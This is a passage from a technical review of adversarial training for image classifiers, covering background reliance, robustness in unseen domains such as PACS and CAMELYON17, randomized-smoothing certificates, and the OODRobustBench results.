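The clearest evidence comes from pasting objects onto new backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has several altered test sets. In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it gives no information about the label. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain the same kind of cut-and-paste artefacts, which largely cancel in the subtraction.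 Five ordinary networks trained on ImageNet had gaps of 6.0 to 13.6 points.

Moayeri and colleagues found larger gaps in nine of their ten ℓ2-trained networks, and in five of their ten ℓ∞-trained networks, than in the ordinary baselines. A less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, so they also divided each gap by the network's accuracy on Mixed-Same. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 loses 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds become random, and the one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 loses 18.9%.

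Waterbirds has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, with each bird pasted onto a land or water background. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. They compared accuracy on matching and mismatched test images. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary baseline of the same size.

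They repeated the experiments on six more architectures. The ImageNet-9 gap was 50% larger in a Wide ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 than in the ordinary version. For each of the other five architectures, they trained one network with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the results also supported their findings.

Lower clean accuracy could explain some of these gaps too. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how object size and position affect ImageNet models, cites earlier work concluding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues compared each adversarially trained network with an ordinary network of the same architecture, and the ordinary network was always more accurate. They could have compared networks of similar accuracy, because their adversarially trained DenseNet scores 67.0% on ImageNet, slightly more than their ordinary ShuffleNet (64.3%)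 and MobileNet (65.3%).

Clean accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. On Waterbirds, even the networks trained with the smallest ℓ2 budget had larger gaps than the ordinary ones, although their ImageNet accuracy was only about two points lower. The two attack norms can also be compared at similar accuracy, using the pairs of networks in each row of the table above. Across both ResNet sizes, the ℓ2-trained network is the more accurate one in nine of the ten pairs. If larger gaps came only from lower accuracy, the ℓ2-trained networks should have had slightly smaller gaps than the ℓ∞-trained ones. Instead, their gaps exceeded the baseline more often than those of the ℓ∞-trained networks, which fits the theory's prediction that reliance on spurious features depends on the norm.

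The Waterbirds result has another possible explanation. Adversarially trained networks give less weight to fine detail, which may be what distinguishes many of the birds. The new final layer might then use the background because the network supplies little useful information about the bird. Accuracy on mismatched images falls under either explanation, but in this one the cause would be weaker core features more than a new preference for spurious ones.

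Some results contradict the linear model, in which ordinary training already ignores spurious features. In a few cases, a Wide ResNet-50 seems to have relied less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training than after ordinary training. Moayeri and colleagues note that lower accuracy may account for some of the smaller gaps, but they don't explain the rest.

More recent work has not settled the question. In the 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues, ℓ∞ training can reduce reliance on spurious features, but the experiments use only synthetic data. *Corner Cases* also cites a study that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious cues and found that the training data influenced reliance on such cues more than the training method did. If that holds generally, background reliance depends more on the training images than on whether the training is adversarial.

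### A spurious cue that helps against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also asked whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 images by raising every value in the red or green channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five became greener, while the rest received the opposite colour. The researchers varied the ratio of usual to opposite colour from 1 to 1, where colour carries no information about the class, to 19 to 1. They trained ResNet-18s without attacks, then attacked them on test images with the same ratio as the training images.

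Accuracy under attack rose as the correlation between colour and class grew stronger. Clean accuracy also rose, but the gain under attack was up to four times as large. A cue based on brightness had a similar effect.

This result makes sense because the cue is large compared with the attacker's budget. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can remove only about an eighth of a colour change of 0.25. In ℓ2, the same change to one channel of a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of 8, sixteen times the usual budget of 0.5. The attacker therefore can't easily hide which half of the classes an image probably belongs to, and has to make the model confuse classes within that half.

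Moayeri and colleagues also found this effect with backgrounds. They fine-tuned networks on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand and attacked each network on the kind of images it was tuned on. The informative backgrounds in Mixed-Same raised both clean and robust accuracy for every network, and in nearly all cases they raised robust accuracy more.

In all these experiments, the cue still predicts the label at test time. If the colours were reversed, the network that benefited most from them would probably lose the most accuracy. High robust accuracy on in-distribution data can therefore depend partly on a cue that will be absent elsewhere.

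### Do spurious features cause vulnerability?

These findings conflict with a common explanation of adversarial examples, which is that networks are vulnerable because they rely on spurious correlations. The best-known related account is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues blame features that are useful but not robust. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if

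$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

for some $\rho>0$, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some $\gamma>0$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

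Two experiments support the account. In one, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. For each original image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's internal response matched its response to the original. The new picture kept the original's label and contained mainly the features that the network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy on the original test set, both with and without attacks. When they used an ordinary network to build the set instead, training on it produced good accuracy without attacks but almost no accuracy under attack.

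In the other experiment, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then used that wrong class as the label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to any person. A network trained on these apparently mislabelled images still classified normal test images well. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that help predict the class in normal images.

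This is good evidence that non-robust features exist and contribute to vulnerability, but not that they are spurious. The definition of a non-robust feature depends only on whether an attacker can destroy its correlation with the label, not on whether the feature determines the label. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

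In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) explicitly blame spurious correlations for adversarial vulnerability. In their causal model, an image has two independent causes, content and style, and only the content determines the label. Independent causes become associated once their joint effect is known. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn and learns that it has not rained will think it more likely that a sprinkler was on. Similarly, style becomes associated with the label once the image is given. A network can learn this association, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker exploits it.

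They added a term to the adversarial training loss that makes the association between style and label similar on clean and attacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. When added to TRADES, the term raised accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 54.6% with almost no change in clean accuracy. The term seems to help a little, but this is weak support for the causal explanation, because the method estimates "style" from directions in the network's internal representation that the main classifier does not use, and the results don't show that these directions correspond to any particular spurious feature.

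Both sides can be right if they are describing different features. Zhang and colleagues restrict their account to imperceptible changes, which can't alter a visible background much. Adversarial training could make a network rely less on faint patterns that an attacker can easily change, and more on backgrounds such as lakes and lawns. Moayeri and colleagues measured only visible cues, so their experiments do not test whether reliance on faint patterns falls.

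The evidence is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that relying on any spurious feature makes a network vulnerable. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) comes close to making this claim, using the example of a network that learns the grass along with the dog. In the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds tests, networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks usually depended more on that kind of background, and the colour cue made attacks harder. How vulnerable a feature makes a network seems to depend on how easily an attacker can alter it, not on whether it is spurious.

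### Combining adversarial training with invariant learning

A modified version of adversarial training might remove reliance on backgrounds even if the ordinary version does not. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined adversarial training with an idea from invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM trains on several domains and looks for an internal representation for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. A background cue that works in one domain and fails in another does not meet this condition.

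Their method, domain-wise adversarial training, computes one perturbation for each domain and adds it to all of that domain's images. For a small budget $\epsilon$, standard adversarial training adds approximately the first of these penalties to the ordinary loss, and the domain-wise version adds the second for each domain:

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\big\|.$$

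The first penalty averages the size of the loss gradient over images. The second averages the gradients themselves and then takes the size of that average, so directions that differ between images cancel out. If a pixel's gradient is +1 for one image and −1 for another, it contributes 1 to the first penalty and nothing to the second. The second penalty therefore keeps only what the images of a domain have in common, such as green grass behind every animal. Xin and colleagues prove that the penalty in the practical version of IRM is the square of a reweighted form of the second penalty, apart from a bias term.

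They tested accuracy without attacks on the PACS, CMNIST, NICO and Terra Incognita datasets. CMNIST contains digits whose colour correlates with the label, NICO contains objects in various contexts, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

| Training | CMNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
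| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

The domain-wise method achieves a large gain only on CMNIST, and only when Xin and colleagues choose among trained models by their accuracy on the test domain. A designer can't do this for an unseen domain. When they chose models using the training domains instead, ordinary training averaged 52.0% accuracy and their method 52.1%. In the domain where colour is associated with the wrong label, both classified only about 10% of digits correctly, so both networks were relying almost entirely on colour.

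On the other datasets, the gains are half a point or less. Standard adversarial training also made little difference on PACS, whereas in Alhamoud and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy by about five points. The difference is probably due to the perturbation budgets, since Xin and colleagues tried only ℓ2 budgets up to 0.1 for this method on PACS.

In their most direct test of background reliance, they trained networks on Mixed-Same and tested them on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary training and 72.6% with the domain-wise method. With 4,185 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

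Xin and colleagues do not report how accurate any of these networks are under attack. There is little reason to expect that training against one perturbation shared by a whole domain would make a network resist an attacker who computes a new one for each image. Their experiments therefore do not show whether one network can both resist attacks and ignore backgrounds.

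## Whether robustness survives in an unseen domain

A network that resists attacks on familiar images may lose that resistance on images from a new source. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this directly by attacking networks on such images in four datasets. Adversarially trained networks kept most of their robustness on three datasets and almost none on the fourth.

### Four datasets with one domain held out

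Besides PACS, which has about 10,000 images in seven classes, they used OfficeHome, VLCS and TerraIncognita. OfficeHome covers 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs), with 2,427 to 4,439 images per style according to *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). VLCS combines several photo collections, and *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that these differ mainly in background and viewpoint. TerraIncognita contains the wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

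Alhamoud and colleagues compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training, PGD training and TRADES. They trained each network, a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights, on all domains but one, and chose among trained versions using held-out images from the training domains. PGD training gave equal weight to the loss on clean and attacked images, and used five PGD steps to find the attacks. TRADES had a weight of 3 on its second term. Attacks in both training and testing had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

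The table gives averages over four runs, with robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack. "Withstood" is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

| Dataset and training | Clean, familiar | Robust, familiar | Withstood, familiar | Clean, unseen | Robust, unseen | Withstood, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
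| PACS, PGD | 92.8% | 76.0% | 82% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 75% |
| PACS, TRADES | 91.2% | 79.9% | 88% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 80% |
| OfficeHome, PGD | 72.0% | 52.3% | 73% | 52.2% | 34.0% | 65% |
| OfficeHome, TRADES | 69.1% | 54.5% | 79% | 48.5% | 35.8% | 74% |
| VLCS, PGD | 79.7% | 58.8% | 74% | 69.2% | 47.1% | 68% |
| VLCS, TRADES | 78.6% | 63.0% | 80% | 69.4% | 52.8% | 76% |
| TerraIncognita, PGD | 71.6% | 52.9% | 74% | 27.5% | 4.0% | 14% |
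| TerraIncognita, TRADES | 69.8% | 58.6% | 84% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 22% |

Networks with standard training never exceeded 1.6% robust accuracy, on familiar or unseen domains.

On PACS, the robust accuracy of the network with PGD training fell from 76.0% to 56.7% in the unseen domain. If the network had still withstood 82% of attacks on images it classified correctly, the loss of clean accuracy alone would have lowered its robust accuracy to 61.6%. Greater vulnerability to attack therefore explains about 5 of the 19 points lost, compared with about 4 of 18 on OfficeHome and 4 of 12 on VLCS. On all three datasets, most of the loss comes from more mistakes on unattacked images, and the images the network still classifies correctly are nearly as hard to attack as before.

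On TerraIncognita, by contrast, the attack flipped 26% of the correctly classified images from familiar camera locations and 86% of those from the unseen one. The gap between clean and robust accuracy barely reflects this difference, growing only from 18.8 to 23.6 points. It could not have exceeded 27.5 points at the unseen location, because the network classified only 27.5% of those images correctly without an attack.

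Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. Their results support this for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, but contradict it for TerraIncognita. They also find that networks that are more robust on familiar domains are more robust on unseen ones. This holds when comparing training methods on the same dataset, since TRADES produces more robust networks than PGD training on both familiar and unseen domains in all four datasets. It does not hold when comparing datasets. With PGD training, robust accuracy on familiar domains is nearly the same for OfficeHome (52.3%) and TerraIncognita (52.9%), but on unseen domains it is 34.0% for OfficeHome and 4.0% for TerraIncognita.

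Doubling the attack budget to 4/255 changes little. With PGD training, the share of attacks withstood still falls between the training domains and the unseen one, from 73% to 64% on PACS and from 69% to 14% on TerraIncognita. The only hint of improvement is with TRADES on TerraIncognita, where robust accuracy in the unseen domain rises from 5.5% at 2/255 to 10.5% at 4/255, despite the stronger attack. Results varied by about 4 points between runs, so this result needs repeating.

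Alhamoud and colleagues don't explain the collapse in robustness on TerraIncognita. Reliance on backgrounds could be the cause, because a fixed camera photographs the same scenery every time, but robustness mostly survived on VLCS, where backgrounds and viewpoints also shift. A network this inaccurate may also get many of its correct answers by a margin so narrow that a small change overturns them. Measuring the margins would test this.

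### No gain in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domain on every dataset. Standard training reached 80.2% on PACS, 58.9% on OfficeHome, 74.6% on VLCS and 44.1% on TerraIncognita. PGD training scored 5 to 7 points lower on the first three and almost 17 points lower on TerraIncognita.

Little of this loss comes from the shift. Even on familiar domains, PGD training caused losses of 5.0 points on OfficeHome, 4.6 on VLCS and 15.1 on TerraIncognita. PACS was the only dataset where the loss was much larger in the unseen domain (5.0 points) than in the familiar ones (1.9).

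The result surprised Alhamoud and colleagues because earlier work had suggested that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which should help them classify drawings. Many such networks do beat ordinary ones on ImageNet-R. The results probably differ because ImageNet networks train almost entirely on photographs, whereas a PACS network with one domain held out still trains on at least two kinds of drawing or painting. The PACS network therefore has less to gain from a method that discourages reliance on photographic texture.

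### Randomized smoothing and certified radii

Even AutoAttack can miss an adversarial example. Certified defences instead prove that no input change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The most scalable method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method takes any classifier $f$, shows it many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most frequent answer:

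$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. $R$ is the certified radius. If $p_B=1-p_A$, it simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a network that gives the same answer for 99% of noisy copies has a radius of 1.16, one at 90% has 0.64, and one at 60% has 0.13.

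For two classes, the proof goes as follows.

1. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. Many different classifiers $f$ would give the top class with probability $p_A$ before the move. The proof looks for the one that the move harms most.
3. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move, it gives the top class with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
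4. This stays above one half, so the majority answer stays the same, as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Ford and colleagues used this formula for ordinary networks, where it is only an estimate. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Alhamoud and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Noise also lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues report for a radius of 0.5 classifies 67% of clean images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 2, the figures are 57% and 19%.

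The theorem holds regardless of where the image comes from, so a certificate for a sketch is as valid as one for a photograph, even if the network has never seen a sketch. However, the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A shift can make the answer wrong, and it can also shrink the radius by making the network less consistent under noise.

### Certified robustness on PACS

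On PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius of a ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. This figure probably leaves out the loss of accuracy. They describe it as an average over correctly classified samples, and networks they trained with noise were 15 to 20% less accurate, in relative terms, on noisy images from the unseen domain than on noisy images from familiar domains. If misclassified images had counted as a radius of zero, the average would have fallen by about 15 to 20% as well, unless the radii of the correctly classified images had grown. A 6% drop among correctly classified images would fit the AutoAttack results, where the share of attacks withstood fell from 82% to 75%, a relative drop of 8%.

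*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that an average radius can also hide what happens to difficult images. Raising the network's consistency on an image from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius as much as raising it from 0% to 76%. Given enough noisy samples, even a classifier that gives every image the same label can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The average could therefore stay the same in a new domain while many images lose all their protection. Certified accuracy (the share of images that are correct and have at least a given radius) is more informative. Alhamoud and colleagues plot it too, and their curves show that a considerable part of it carries over.

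They extended the test to geometric changes with DeformRS, which adds the noise to the settings of a transformation. For rotation, it adds noise to the angle, and the certificate then covers every angle up to a limit. They also tested translation, scaling, general affine changes and smooth warps built from cosine waves. Certified accuracy carried over for all the geometric changes too.

To see why, Alhamoud and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on altered images for models trained with and without the same kind of alteration. The table gives accuracy on familiar domains, then on the unseen one, at their strength setting of 0.5.

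| Alteration | Without training on it | With training on it | Gain, familiar | Gain, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6%, 21.2% | 86.4%, 68.7% | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Cosine warp | 23.7%, 19.4% | 70.0%, 41.5% | 46.3 | 22.1 |
| Affine | 50.5%, 40.9% | 74.7%, 53.5% | 24.1 | 12.6 |
| Rotation | 75.3%, 61.3% | 90.4%, 70.2% | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| Translation | 86.7%, 73.2% | 90.1%, 73.7% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
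| Scaling | 90.3%, 76.5% | 92.9%, 78.3% | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Networks that learned to tolerate an alteration on familiar images also tolerated it better on new ones. About three quarters of the gain carried over for noise, but only about half for warps and affine changes. Tolerance of noise may depend less on what the images show than tolerance of warps and affine changes does.

Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-Base, a transformer, raised the average certified radius in the unseen domain for pixel changes and for every deformation. This is a good reason to use ViT-Base, but it doesn't show that a transformer loses less when the domain changes, because ViT-Base also had higher certified accuracy on familiar domains.

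### Visual similarity is a poor predictor

It would be useful to know in advance how much robustness a new domain will cost. Alhamoud and colleagues tried to predict it from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how different two collections of images look. To compute it, one passes both collections through a pretrained network, records the network's internal features for each image, and fits a normal distribution to each set of features. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$,

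$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

This is the squared $W_2$ distance between the two normal distributions. A higher value means that the collections look less alike.

Alhamoud and colleagues held out each PACS domain in turn and compared its FID from the other three with the change in average certified radius. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains on both FID (34.3) and R-FID, a variant designed to be more robust, yet they kept the most certified robustness. For translations, the average radius was 0.1 larger on the unseen photographs than on the paintings, cartoons and sketches used for training.

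The most likely explanation is that these networks had already learned from photographs, since they all started from weights trained on ImageNet. FID compares the new domain only with the three training domains, not with ImageNet's million photographs. Training the same networks from random weights would test this explanation, but Alhamoud and colleagues did not do so. The experiment covers only four domains, so it can show that FID sometimes fails badly, but not how often. The result does not contradict the conditional Wasserstein bound, which is only an upper limit on the change.

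Results in *DART* (2024), a paper on adapting robust networks to unlabelled images, also show that robustness can vary widely between new domains even when clean accuracy does not. Networks trained adversarially on PACS photographs alone had a clean accuracy of about 70% on each of the other three domains. Under AutoAttack, they scored 31.1% on paintings, 48.6% on cartoons and 59.6% on sketches. They withstood 44% of attacks on the paintings they had classified correctly and 86% on the sketches, although a painting usually looks more like a photograph than a sketch does. This may be because bold lines on blank paper are hard to disguise with small pixel changes.

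A designer who has unlabelled images from the new domain can recover much of the lost robustness, though the domain is then no longer unseen. Adversarial training on those images, with labels guessed by a model, raised the networks' AutoAttack accuracy to 58.5% on paintings, 77.1% on cartoons and 75.1% on sketches. More varied training images may help even without access to the new domain. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) held out the PACS sketches and added images from a diffusion model to the training data, which made networks more accurate on attacked sketches than the usual augmentations did. The paper used only PGD and a one-step attack, so the benefit might be smaller under AutoAttack.

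### A new hospital

CAMELYON17 is a more practical test. It contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to identify whether an image shows a tumour. Alhamoud and colleagues trained models on images from four hospitals and tested them on images from the fifth, again using AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Training | Clean, familiar | Robust, familiar | Clean, new hospital | Robust, new hospital |
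|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 67.6% |

With PGD training, clean accuracy fell by 4 points between hospitals and robust accuracy fell by 22. The share of attacks withstood dropped from 87% to 67%, which explains about 19 of the 22 points, whereas on PACS lower clean accuracy explained most of the loss. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have had almost no warning of the drop in robust accuracy. The remaining robust accuracy of 61% is also less impressive than it looks, because with two equally common classes, a program that always answered "tumour" would score 50% under any attack.

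Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that adversarial training preserved clean accuracy because attacks resemble the real differences between hospitals. But the standard network's clean accuracy also fell by only 4 points, so this explanation is unnecessary. According to a summary on Alhamoud's website, adversarial training improves accuracy in the unseen domain as well as robustness. The table instead shows clean accuracy 2 to 3 points lower with adversarial training, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

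Certified robustness to pixel changes also fell by roughly a quarter at the new hospital, four times the drop on PACS. Certificates for rotation barely changed, probably because rotated tissue looks much like any other tissue.

### Certified defences under corruptions

Corruptions can damage certified robustness far more than a change of artistic style. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), Sun, Mehra and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They grouped the corruptions by the spatial frequencies they affect: high (noise, pixelation and JPEG compression), middle (blur and elastic distortion) and low (fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast). The table gives average certified radii, with misclassified images counted as zero. In the table, "Noise" refers to standard training for smoothing, and FourierMix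 is their own method.

| Dataset and training | Clean | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

For the CIFAR-10 network trained on noise, high-frequency corruptions shrink the average radius by 6% and low-frequency ones by 35%. On ImageNet, they shrink it by 36% and 74%. Two more advanced training methods give larger radii on clean images, but those radii shrink just as sharply in fog and similar conditions. Other networks classify the corrupted images accurately, so the images are not too difficult.

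The frequency explanation for adversarial training applies here too, because training on Gaussian noise also teaches a network to rely on low frequencies.

FourierMix therefore trains on images with random changes at all frequencies and penalizes inconsistent predictions for different versions of the same image. This helps, but the frequency changes account for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, a simpler consistency penalty alone raises the low-frequency figure from 0.301 to 0.346, about half of FourierMix's total improvement. On ImageNet, even FourierMix loses 68% of its average radius under low-frequency corruptions.

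A broken spurious correlation can be just as harmful. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested a smoothed classifier on the coloured digits of CMNIST, with the link between colour and label reversed at test time. Accuracy was 21% and the average certified radius 0.07, compared with 72% and 0.37 on digits without colour. If these averages count wrong answers as zero, the average radius among correct answers fell from about 0.51 to 0.33. So most of the drop in the overall average came from wrong answers, and the rest from less consistent predictions where colour and shape pointed to different labels.

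Qiao and colleagues propose using invariant risk minimisation to learn a representation that ignores such cues, then applying the smoothing to that representation. They build the encoder so that it can't enlarge distances, so a small pixel change can only cause a small change in the representation. The guarantee against attacks is sound, but it extends across domains only if the encoder has found features that determine the label in every domain, which can't be verified from the certificate.

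### Later tests in medicine and audio

Medical studies often use "robustness" to refer to only one of two problems, adversarial attacks or distribution shift. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's rules on AI, compares two studies of disease detection from images. One study attacked its network, and the other trained its network on Chinese data and tested it on American data. Even without an attacker, performance on familiar data is an unreliable guide to performance on new data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) compared two networks on collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and found that the one that performed better on the original dataset performed worse than the other on a different dataset.

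In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with data augmentation to classify mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. They report that their method resisted attacks better and was more accurate under distribution shift than six alternatives, and that its accuracy on clean images was high.

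The largest gains in accuracy without an attack are on corrupted images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks with TRADES at 4/255 on five sets of small medical images. On tissue images, balanced accuracy (the average over classes) fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the original test set but rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted versions. On retinal scans, it fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on the original test set and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on corrupted versions. Accuracy on corrupted images rose for every set except the chest X-rays for pneumonia.

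The ordinary networks in this comparison were easy to beat because they had not been trained on corruptions and their accuracy had nearly collapsed. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training might narrow the gap, and that they did not test data from other hospitals. Adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy on CAMELYON17, which includes a shift between hospitals. Mouton and colleagues also attacked only uncorrupted images, on which robust accuracy was between 57% and 74%, so their results don't show how much robust accuracy would remain on corrupted images.

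Changing the type of attack may work better than changing its size. Hospitals stain slides differently and use different microscopes, so *Large-scale cervical precancerous screening via AI-assisted cytology whole slide image analysis* (2024) trained on adversarial colour changes and tested on data from ten unseen hospitals. It reports better generalisation for its whole training scheme, which also included ordinary augmentation.

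In audio, adversarial training improved clean performance on shifted data but gave little protection against strong attacks. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* trained networks mostly on recordings of single birds and tested them on field recordings from seven places. The average precision of its best network rose from 0.38 to 0.42. Gains tended to be larger on test recordings that differed more from the training recordings, as measured by a Fréchet distance. The rank correlations were 0.75 for one kind of adversarial training and 0.43 for the other, but seven datasets are too few to rule out chance.

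The study also tested the networks against ten-step PGD and scored how much of their performance remained, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.01, adversarial training raised the best network's score from 0.03 to 0.15. At 0.05, every network scored below 0.01, even those adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1. That training used a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks trained this way at a large budget can have no resistance to PGD.

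## Predicting robustness after a shift from robustness before it

Alhamoud and colleagues compared too few networks on each dataset to show whether a network's robust accuracy on familiar images predicts its robust accuracy on new ones. Li and colleagues tested 706 networks for *OODRobustBench* and found that it usually does. When they plotted robust accuracy on shifted images against robust accuracy on ordinary test images, most adversarially trained networks fell close to a straight line. The line fits averages over many shifts better than it fits some single corruptions. Extending the line to a perfectly robust network also implies a ceiling on what existing methods can achieve, but that conclusion is much less certain than the line.

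### Networks, shifts and the attack

Of the 706 networks, 396 were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other 15 were trained against other kinds of attack or against corruptions. Almost 190 networks came from published work, many through RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models on unshifted data. Li and colleagues trained most of the rest, using PGD training, TRADES and variants of both on 20 architectures. They discarded networks whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 percentage points.

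The 23 shifts are the 15 standard corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC and CIFAR10-R) and four for ImageNet (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet). On shifted images, the attacker has the same norm and budget as in training. The overall score gives natural shifts and corruptions equal weight:

$$R_{\text{shift}}=\frac12\Big(\frac14\sum_{i}R_i\;+\;\frac1{75}\sum_{j,s}R_{j,s}\Big).$$

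$R_i$ is robust accuracy on natural shift $i$, and $R_{j,s}$ is robust accuracy under corruption $j$ at severity $s$. There are 15 corruptions, each at five severities. Each natural test set therefore makes up an eighth of the score and each corruption a thirtieth, so a natural test set such as CIFAR10-R counts almost four times as much as a corruption such as fog.

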